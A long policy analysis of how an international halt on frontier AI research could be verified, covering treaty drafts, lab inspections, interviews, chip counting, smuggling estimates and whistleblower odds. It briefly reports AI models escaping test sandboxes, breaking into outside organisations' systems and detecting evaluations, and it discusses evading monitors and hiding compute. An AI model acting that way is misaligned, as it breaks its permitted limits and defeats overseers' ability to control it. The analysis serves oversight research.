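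MeriTalk reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. According to the sponsors' summary, developers would have to remove this ability and the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks under the agency's supervision.

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had escaped an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

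The objection is strong if the law bans an ability, since a model that has broken into other people's computers clearly has that ability. The sponsors may reply that a developer could remove the ability and keep the model, because their summary calls for destroying only superintelligence itself. But attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, so removing the ability could make the model much less useful.

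MIRI's compute limits avoid this difficulty, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts but may not find out what the finished model can do until after committing the crime. However, the sponsors' summary contains no limit on publishing research, so Congress would not have to decide which papers were dangerous.

### Three hard cases for a research ban

Deciding what to restrict is the hardest part of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. A narrower definition, however, might encourage researchers to develop new kinds of AI just outside it. They name general categories of restricted research, which they expect to change, and leave the Research Controls division to set the boundaries, including the line between controlled and banned work.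 The draft therefore gives a procedure for defining restricted research, but no definition precise enough for a scientist to apply before starting a project.

Neither the draft nor the treaty text that accompanies the book is clear about whether it would ban research on faster inference, which would let the same chips answer more questions. The draft's clause on algorithms covers only training methods, but the drafters' notes include advances in inference among the work a ban would need to cover. The treaty text restricts improvements in the efficiency of using AI, but only improvements to the methods that create frontier models. Its definition of those methods excludes anything that leaves a trained model's numbers unchanged. It would therefore ban a new network design that ran faster, but probably not a better way to schedule users' requests, even though better scheduling could also let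 a company's AI agents do more research on the same chips.

A safety method that also raises ability is an even harder case. Suppose researchers find a way to train a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. The model would mislead people less often, and it would probably get better at long tasks too. The November draft has no general exemption for safety research, so the ban would cover the method if it raised ability significantly, whatever its inventors intended. The Research Controls division could class the work as controlled and let it continue, but the inventors could not try the method in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had whitelisted it.

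If officials refused too often, they would hold back the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only when safety researchers have a years-long record of solving safety problems. Approving too freely would give developers a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research.

Under Plan A, the inventors would publish the method, and governments would then argue over whether companies could use it. Governments would not have to define restricted research in advance, but any covert project would already have the method.

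The MIRI draft explicitly restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. But the drafters acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their definition can include hardware designed for something else if people can effectively repurpose it, so a better graphics chip for games could qualify. The drafters also want engineers to develop chips with built-in monitoring that inspectors could check remotely. If such a chip were also faster than existing ones, designing it would strengthen verification but also count as restricted research.

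## Monitoring known researchers and laboratories

A government that bans some AI research has to decide whose work to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the possible groups range from a few hundred people to tens of millions, depending on how skilled someone must be before inspectors check their work.

Their estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies comes mostly from counting names. Six papers and announcements on leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and China's Kimi K2, list 2,708 contributors in total. Anthropic, xAI and some others publish no such lists, so the group roughly doubled the number. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, so the estimate may already be low.

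The estimate that only hundreds of people are critical has much weaker support. It rests on common belief in the field and on a 2025 remark by David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory. He guessed that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a hugely expensive stock of chips to build a leading model. His guess covers only the people an executive would put in charge, and many others could presumably do useful work on a secret project.

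If everyone on the list has an interview every three months, and an interviewer can complete 200 interviews a year, including preparation and writing up, each interviewer can cover 50 people.

| Who is on the list | Number of people | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds (500 assumed) | 10 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 100 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 1,400 |
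| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 20,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions (20 million assumed) | 400,000 |

For comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors worldwide, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University study of past inspection regimes by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. An agency of that size could interview the staff of the top companies. Covering everyone who attends the big conferences would take fourteen times as many inspectors, and covering the group in the last row of the table would mean watching a large part of the world's software industry.

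Hardware workers are easier to monitor than one might expect for such a large group, because inspectors could watch companies instead of individuals. Chip designers depend on specialised software from a few suppliers, and only a handful of manufacturers can make the most advanced chips, so a small group of rogue engineers would struggle to produce its own.

Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of AI researchers in total, and interviewing them would take several hundred interviewers or more. A shorter list would be cheaper and less intrusive to monitor, but it would go out of date. If the halt lasted for decades, most experts would eventually be people who were students or children when it began, and a state planning to cheat could train experts who had never appeared on any list.

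### One laboratory's year under inspection

Scher's catalogue contains 28 measures: eight for discovering covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for checking the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. A hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff trained frontier models before the agreement. It now sells access to those models and does permitted research on an AI system that reads medical scans.

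In January the company declares its staff, sites, computers and projects to the inspectors. At least five employees from different divisions also sign a statement that nobody there is doing or planning restricted research. Scher models this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Inspectors could catch a crude omission by comparing the declaration with the payroll or the electricity bill. Scher admits that signed statements, though cheap, would do nothing against a highly competent adversary.

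Before starting a project, the scan team registers a plan, and inspectors or their software check whether it would probably lead to restricted research. This would mainly prevent accidents. It would also leave researchers with one less excuse, because banned work found later would mean that either the reviewers had misjudged the plan or somebody had bypassed registration, itself a flagrant violation. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. A plan to train the scan reader on fewer images looks harmless, yet it might produce a method that makes all training cheaper.

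Auditors from the verification authority work in the building full time. They can ask people what they are doing, and might notice a team whose daily work has nothing to do with its plan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and now has two at each. But a reactor has an approved design and operating limits that inspectors can check it against. An auditor in a laboratory has to judge unfamiliar ideas, and could easily miss a few people working in the usual way on a slightly different problem.

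Scher gives automated code review the highest priority among the measures for declared organisations. An AI system would read all the company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm in the scan project. The company could keep most of its secrets because the inspectors would not have to see the rest, but the inspectors would need proof that the system had reviewed all the code. The system would also have to be good at finding violations, hard to trick, and unlikely to sabotage the inspection.

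AI agents now do some of the research, so inspectors would need to check their instructions and output as well. AI companies already use automated classifiers to detect customers seeking help with prohibited activities, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the classifiers covered everything would be much harder, and a user or a model might disguise the work.

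Monitoring software on work computers records what employees do on them. Many companies already use it to stop leaks, but giving foreign inspectors oversight of it would be new. A violation might show up as training code copied to a private device, or experiments run from an account that no project uses. The software does not record activity on a personal laptop or a conversation over lunch. Scher proposes making high-risk researchers work in secure rooms without their own devices, and checking door records and network traffic, as some employers do to catch people with a secret second job. Researchers could still think about the problem at home.

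Suppose that in June the scan team finds that its method for learning from fewer images also works for general language models. Under the MIRI draft, each government would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries and pass the reports to the Research Controls division. If the team kept quiet, inspectors might find the result in the experiment logs and ask why nobody had reported it. An honest report would protect the team, but its members would still know the method.

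At the end of the year, outside testers examine the company's models. With training and research restricted, a model should not improve much, so an unexplained gain would suggest that someone had broken a rule. Scher treats such results only as a reason to investigate. Researchers cannot predict well how much ability a given amount of training should produce, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them.

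### What interviews can find out

Interviewers would ask the company's researchers what they had worked on since the ban began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from whistleblowing, since the interviewers want employees to reveal a violation without meaning to. For example, two members of a team might describe the same project differently, or a specialist in training methods might be unable to explain what he had done for several months. To protect commercial secrets, the parties could agree in advance on a narrow range of questions.

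Such interviews have good precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews as highly feasible within a year and recommends holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The MIRI draft would let an official from the researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. This is a reasonable protection in an honest country, but if the state is running the secret project, its official would hear whatever the researcher revealed.

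Interviews depend on people being bad at lying, and a state could coach them to lie better. Baker and colleagues say interviews could be relatively robust if lie detection were more reliable. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their personnel, but scientists have not established that the polygraph is a reliable screening tool. Scher proposes funding research into better methods and using weak results only to decide whom to investigate.

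Screening every researcher with a polygraph could force inspectors to investigate many innocent people. Suppose that ten of the 5,000 people at the top companies are breaking the ban, and that the test catches eight of every ten liars and wrongly flags one honest person in ten. It would flag 507 people, of whom 499 would be innocent. If inspectors tested all 70,000 conference attendees and there were still only ten violators, they would have to clear about 7,000 innocent people to find the same eight. These error rates are only illustrative, but any test with a noticeable error rate has this problem when violators are rare. Polygraphs make more sense for questioning a few people whom other evidence already implicates.

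### Review before publication

Before publishing a paper, the scan team sends it to the authorities, who check it for restricted research. They see the finished result, which is easier to judge than a plan. A violation might be a general training method in a paper presented as medical research. Someone doing secret research would not submit it, so the review mainly stops honest researchers from spreading a dangerous idea by mistake.

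That still helps, because nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people have read it. But computer scientists often work partly in public, putting their code in open repositories long before a paper is ready. Scher notes that people in high-risk fields would have to give this up.

The most far-reaching precedent is the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, which makes nuclear weapons information secret automatically. Applying the rule requires officials who can decide every day exactly what it covers. The National Nuclear Security Administration does this for nuclear secrets, and the Research Controls division would do it for AI. The nuclear task is easier because bomb physics is a fairly narrow subject with few civilian uses.

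The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extends further into ordinary technology. If a US patent application might affect national security, the government can refuse the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose, publish or even use the invention. Over the decades, it has issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography.

A patent office can screen inventions because inventors submit them to get patents. AI researchers can publish papers online without permission, so a similar law for AI would have to create a checkpoint and punish people who bypassed it. The United States also restricted the export of cryptography under its arms regulations until 1996, but academics had been publishing strong ciphers since the late 1970s. This suggests that secrecy orders can delay the use of an idea without stopping researchers elsewhere from finding it.

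### Training code on the big machines

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared group by checking the company's staff, but they can make such a group's discoveries less useful by reading the code for training runs on declared clusters.

A few researchers with a small hidden cluster might find a promising new method and want to train a large model with it. A run that would take two years on sixteen H100s would take just over a day on 10,000, if they ran as efficiently. Most large clusters would be in declared facilities, so the researchers would be tempted to get the run onto one of those, perhaps through a friendly company.

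Whoever ran the job would have to submit its code, and reviewers checking it against the list of approved methods would probably notice a new one. They would then have evidence that somebody had done restricted research, even if they didn't know where.

The group would have to either risk discovery or stay on its own slow machines. The review would hinder the group most if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best ideas show their full value only in large training runs, because the group could not find out on its own machines how good its method was.

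Scher regards this as one of the most valuable measures in his catalogue, but acknowledges that it can do nothing about a project that both invents its methods and trains its models in a secret data centre. Reviewers would also see many harmless changes, because engineers constantly adjust their training code. A rule that treated every change as suspicious would soon frustrate everyone involved, but if reviewers approved small changes without much scrutiny, a determined group might present a big change as several small ones.

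### Inspecting the whole laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think this monitoring can be much simpler. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, question anyone and read the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything.

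Under the proposed slowdown, the companies would keep doing some research. Inspectors could check whether the jobs using the most compute were for improving AI abilities. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or check what kinds of skills a company was training into a finished model.

Choussat and Khoja argue that human inspectors who can see everything could monitor a slowdown without new verification technology. Sceptics often say a slowdown would have to wait for technology that can verify what chips are doing without exposing trade secrets, and that can withstand tampering by a government. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so giving inspectors access might only require granting them read-only permissions. They accept that rivals would learn secrets this way,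 but think states can already steal most of them. They conclude that an unapproved training run would be as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control.

This seems right for a large training run on a declared cluster. The run would use many chips for days or weeks, and somebody with full access to the logs would notice it. The argument is weaker for small experiments, which look similar whether they are allowed or not. Choussat and Khoja also suggest using AI agents to search the company's data for violations, since people could not read it all. These agents would have the same problems as Scher's automated code reviewers. So the inspectors could start work without a new invention, but how much they found would depend on software that nobody has yet shown to be reliable enough.

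Others who favour preparing for a slowdown are more cautious about the technology. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say their preferred way of pacing AI would be impossible without preparation now, and want the United States to speed up work on verification. Views differ partly because many verification researchers hope to protect secrets, and whole-lab inspection would largely mean giving up that goal.

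Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* raised a more basic limit, that a government could classify a site and keep inspectors out. The reply was that refusing access to a visible site would justify coercion or sabotage, as with nuclear enrichment plants. That may be true, but inspection would then have failed, and other governments would have to act on suspicion.

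### Outsiders already inside the companies

A milder form of laboratory monitoring is already under way in the United States. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reports that Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in September 2026, and that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems. The evaluators are to check whether the company follows its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models during training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

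Employee-level access also has limits. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* describes the evaluators' access to Anthropic's offices and tools as limited, although they may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, an early example of what such an arrangement makes public, is heavily redacted. Treaty inspectors could likewise report a violation without publishing the method behind it.

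In early December six large American companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes a White House statement to this effect in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The promises are voluntary and concern safety, and the auditors would not be looking for forbidden research.

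Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but the rules don't give independent evaluators an ongoing presence in laboratories, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Inspecting whole laboratories would therefore be a bigger change for Chinese companies than for the American companies that have already agreed to let outsiders in.

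### False alarms and the supply of inspectors

Even good software could give inspectors too many false alarms to check. Suppose the imaginary company's staff and AI agents make 5,000 changes to its code every day, and the reviewing software wrongly flags one harmless change in 200. That makes 25 false alarms a day. If each takes an inspector half a day to resolve, the company needs about 13 inspectors just for this. If the software wrongly flagged one change in 20, the company would need 125, or one for every eight technical staff. Inspectors could set the software to flag fewer changes, but then it would miss more of the subtle violations, which the on-site auditors would probably miss too.

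Past treaties have managed with few inspectors because the inspectors usually had something definite to look for. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks coming out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They could weigh and scan a vehicle to see whether it might hold a banned missile, without having to understand the research inside the factory. Choussat and Khoja are encouraged by the example of inspectors who counted warheads by hand, but it is much easier to agree on a count than on whether an experiment advances AI.

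Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that qualified people would also be expensive. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW already loses experience because its staff can stay for only seven years. AI inspectors would also have to keep learning, since AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures for chemical weapons inspections have largely remained valid since 1997.

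One auditor for every 20 of the 5,000 people at the top companies would mean 250 auditors. At $1 million each, they would cost $250 million a year, which the United States and China could easily afford. Finding 250 people who can recognise a disguised advance in AI, and whom both governments trust, would be harder. A complete halt would make recruitment easier because many of the best candidates would lose their jobs. During a slowdown, the companies would still be competing to hire them, and an inspector who hoped to join one of those companies later would have a reason to be lenient with it.

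## Finding undeclared chips and secret projects

Inspectors at known companies would learn little about a data centre that a government had not declared. Finding one means working out how many chips are missing and then looking for the building that holds them, unless somebody involved reveals it first.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, expect finding undeclared chips and secret projects to be the part of chip control that fails first. *How to Catch a GPU* reviews eight proposals for controlling AI chips, and most of the measures in them deal with chips that inspectors already know about. Authorities can cut the power to a monitored data centre that breaks the rules, or shut a factory whose output they cannot track. They can't do either to a building they haven't found, and the buildings they need to find get smaller as AI needs less compute.

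### Counting the chips

Chip accounting starts with production, which is unusually easy to monitor because so few companies are involved. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could compare the number of chips a factory reports with its memory deliveries and seek an explanation for any large mismatch.

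The auditors then follow the sales records from the factory to the server makers and on to the buyers. Governments declare the chips on their territory, with serial numbers where they exist, and inspectors visit to check that the chips are there. Finally, the auditors subtract the declared chips, and any that inspectors have seen destroyed, from the number produced. The remaining chips could be in secret data centres, although many will have broken or ended up in small clusters that nobody has to declare.

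Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how many chips can be traced with public information alone. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

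Investigators can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking for just the biggest sites. Treaty inspectors should do much better, because they could demand sales records that manufacturers keep private. Even so, a 1 per cent error in a count of 20.2 million would leave about 200,000 chips in doubt.

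An accurate count of chips depends on accurate records. If a state makes chips in its own factories, it also supplies the production figures, and inspectors would need to be in the factory to check them. Classified purchases are another gap in the records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for American spy agencies. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, $9 billion would buy almost 290,000. A Chinese negotiator would want those chips counted, and the agencies would presumably resist showing foreigners where they were.

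In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a related objection to Plan A, which would need declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. He argues that such a system will always depend on trust, because each side has to believe the other's first declaration. Sales records reduce that problem because they can show that a country bought more chips than it declared, but they can't show whether the missing chips are in a secret laboratory or a scrapyard.

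### Looking for the buildings

An AI data centre uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs a lot of cooling. This cooling makes large data centres identifiable in satellite images. The smaller the site, the harder it is to spot this way, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |
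| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 chips can fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 chips, however, does not need cooling towers.

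Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his test, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records are a second way to search. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and American officials have identified 137 large cryptomining sites in the United States. A data centre with a hundred-chip cluster would draw 100 kilowatts, making it one of millions of medium-sized customers. A government running a secret project could also order utilities, which supply the records, not to cooperate.

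Inspectors would then visit the suspicious sites. Racks of servers are easy to recognise, so they would have little doubt once inside. The difficulty is the number of visits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. An agency with 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has for chemical weapons, could visit 10,000 sites in a year of 200 working days if they worked in pairs and each pair visited one site a day. They could check all the larger data centres in under six weeks, but might need up to three years for the smaller ones, and a secret site would probably not be on their list.

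All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state were actively concealing a site, inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They stress that they have not studied concealment in much depth, so both ends of this range are uncertain.

The search also gets harder every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips, which need about 6 megawatts each, if it already had the chips. The computing that AI chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so after four years the same computing power would need less than 1 megawatt. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding buildings. If tracking works, inspectors would have to search only for chips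 made before the agreement, which would slowly wear out.

A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's draft treaty forbade this but at first did not make it very hard to do. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated such networks and found a loophole in the draft's original definition of a cluster, which was based on computing speed. The draft now counts memory as well. By the simulation's estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret network and requires five times as many sites.

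MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to maintain them. That seems reasonable for a network big enough to train a frontier model. However, the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and better methods for training over slow connections would reduce the number of sites needed.

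### What smuggling reveals

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results offer some discouraging evidence about how well a government can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

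Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted during export, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of this total. In one, Fortune (2026) reports, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro with organising a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty. The other case is based on tens of thousands of chips that a Singaporean cloud company imported but that were missing from a count of its data centres.

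The analysts then had to guess how much smuggling had gone unnoticed, and the estimated total depends heavily on that guess. Suppose that half of those chips, about 150,000, reached China. If the authorities and the press had discovered 80 per cent of the trade, the true total would be about 190,000. If they had discovered 10 per cent, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range for the discovery rate is 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

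The other method was to estimate how many dealers in China were selling banned chips and how many each sold. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the missing chips. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. The agreement between these two figures is limited support for either, because Epoch AI based its estimate of the dealers' trade largely on the CNAS model.

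A treaty should work better than export controls do. Selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, and reporters found dozens of shops advertising them. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to shut those shops. The United States also has no international register of every chip, and few means of checking where a chip goes after its first sale.

Many of the smuggled chips are probably running in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese authorities could find and declare them if they wanted to. So the 660,000 figure is a much better guide to how many chips can escape the seller's control than to how many could run in secret.

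But the smugglers were mostly private traders seeking profit. A government planning to break a treaty could use its own customs officers and spies, and perhaps its own chip factories. It could also leave smuggled chips out of its opening declaration, which is a good reason to trace them before an agreement starts. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler often exposes earlier shipments, so investigators learn of more shipments than they intercept. Learning of past shipments helps prosecutors, but it might come too late for a treaty meant to stop a project before it succeeds.

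### How much could stay hidden

MIRI guesses that a covert project could have between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the modelling behind the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, China could hold back between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides were competent.

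| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's guess for a covert project | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of today's |
| Plan A's estimate, applied to today's stock | 20,000 to 280,000 | 0.1 to 1.4 per cent |
| Plan A's estimate, applied to its scenario for 2029 | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4 per cent |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1 to 7 per cent |
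| Untraced after further work (Koopmanschap and Barten) | About 1 million | 5 per cent |

The first three rows are forecasts of what a cheat could keep, and the last two describe chips that have left the public record for various reasons. The forecasts are lower, as one would expect, since they assume an agreement with inspectors looking for the chips.

MIRI and Plan A roughly agree on the share of chips a state could hide, and differ mostly in the date they assume. Today's stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, while Plan A's scenario has 200 million by the start of 2029, when its deal begins. Its median estimate for a covert project at that point is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. If the share a state can hide stays the same, waiting three years multiplies the number of hidden chips by ten.

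Under Plan A, the share of chips that are hidden matters more than the absolute number, because a covert project has to outpace public projects with a hundred or more times as much compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that having a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. It gives a covert project in this scenario less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. If the treaty requires a complete halt, the absolute number of hidden chips matters more.

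None of these figures deserves much confidence. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis considerably. MIRI's upper figure is fifty times its lower one, which reflects how little anyone knows about what a determined state could hide.

### From hidden chips to a forbidden model

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then need

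10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.

Dividing this by the number of chips gives the time in seconds, assuming that large clusters are as efficient as small ones.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days |

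MIRI gets its own figure of two years for sixteen chips by assuming that they use a less precise number format, which doubles their top speed, and that they reach 50 per cent of that speed instead of 40.

Someone who keeps to sixteen chips would therefore need years to complete a single forbidden run, as the drafters intended. But a cluster at the bottom of MIRI's range for covert projects would exceed the limit over a long weekend, and inspectors could hardly get permission for a visit before then. To stop such a project, they would have to find it while engineers were still collecting the chips and fitting out the building, which takes far longer than the training.

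Passing the limit would not produce a superintelligence, though, since MIRI set it below the level at which it expected models built with 2025 methods to be dangerous. A project to build models well beyond existing ones would need bigger training runs and many experiments. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 chips about 290 days. That would give inspectors more time, but only while today's methods remain the best available. If methods became a hundred times more efficient, an equivalent run would take about three days.

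### Whether somebody would talk

Hidden data centres need people to build and run them, and any of those people might tell a foreign government or an international agency. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose N people know about the project, it lasts T years, and each person has the same small chance q of reporting it in any year. The chance that one person stays silent for one year is 1 − q. If everyone decides independently, the chance that at least one person reports it is

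1 − (1 − q)^(NT).

With 1,000 people over five years, NT is 5,000.

| Yearly chance that one person reports | 1,000 people, five years | 20 people, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99 per cent | 10 per cent |

The result depends almost entirely on q, which nobody knows. People who believe that large conspiracies always leak are assuming something like the bottom row, while those who think a well-run state programme can keep its secrets are assuming the top one. Both assumptions are easy to defend because under either one, nearly everyone stays silent.

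Independence is a doubtful assumption too. People on a secret project share the same bosses and the same fear of prison, and the security service chose them for their loyalty. If one of them thinks the work is patriotic, the others probably do as well. Suppose a project is equally likely to be loyal, with q at 1 in 100,000, or discontented, with q at 1 in 1,000. Putting the average q into the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of exposure for 1,000 people over five years. But the loyal project has a 5 per cent chance of exposure and the discontented one over 99 per cent, so the real chance is about 52 per cent. Adding people would do little to expose a project where everyone agrees with the work.

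Correlation between people's decisions could also help the inspectors. If a government announced a large reward, or news spread that the project had nearly caused a disaster, many people might become willing to talk at the same time.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowing cases between 1978 and 2020, ranging from fraud to unsafe products. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent seemed to have some moral motive. Money played a part in 27 per cent of the cases, although rewards were seldom on offer. One in five cases came from the intelligence sector, which suggests that some people with security clearances still report wrongdoing.

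In the 19 cases where continuing wrongdoing had a known end, it lasted a median of about three years, and two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of finding out, but half of them began by telling somebody inside the organisation, which would risk arrest in a secret state project.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act deterred people from reporting. Colleagues in the same office would share these deterrents, which is another reason to doubt that they would decide independently whether to report.

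These cases cannot supply a value for q. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample contains only whistleblowers who succeeded and became well known, so it leaves out secrets that everyone kept. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were also American, and an employee of a Chinese or Russian weapons laboratory who informed would face much worse than losing a job. The study is more useful as a guide to what might raise q. Beri and Baker recommend measures such as large rewards, anonymous reporting and protection from violence, and suggest special American visas for foreign informants.

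A reward scheme also attracts many useless tips. Beri and Baker report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. An AI agency would have to find the few good leads quickly, or a project could finish while the report about it sat in a queue. That delay would add to the wait for the first report, which averages a year even with 1,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of reporting (q).

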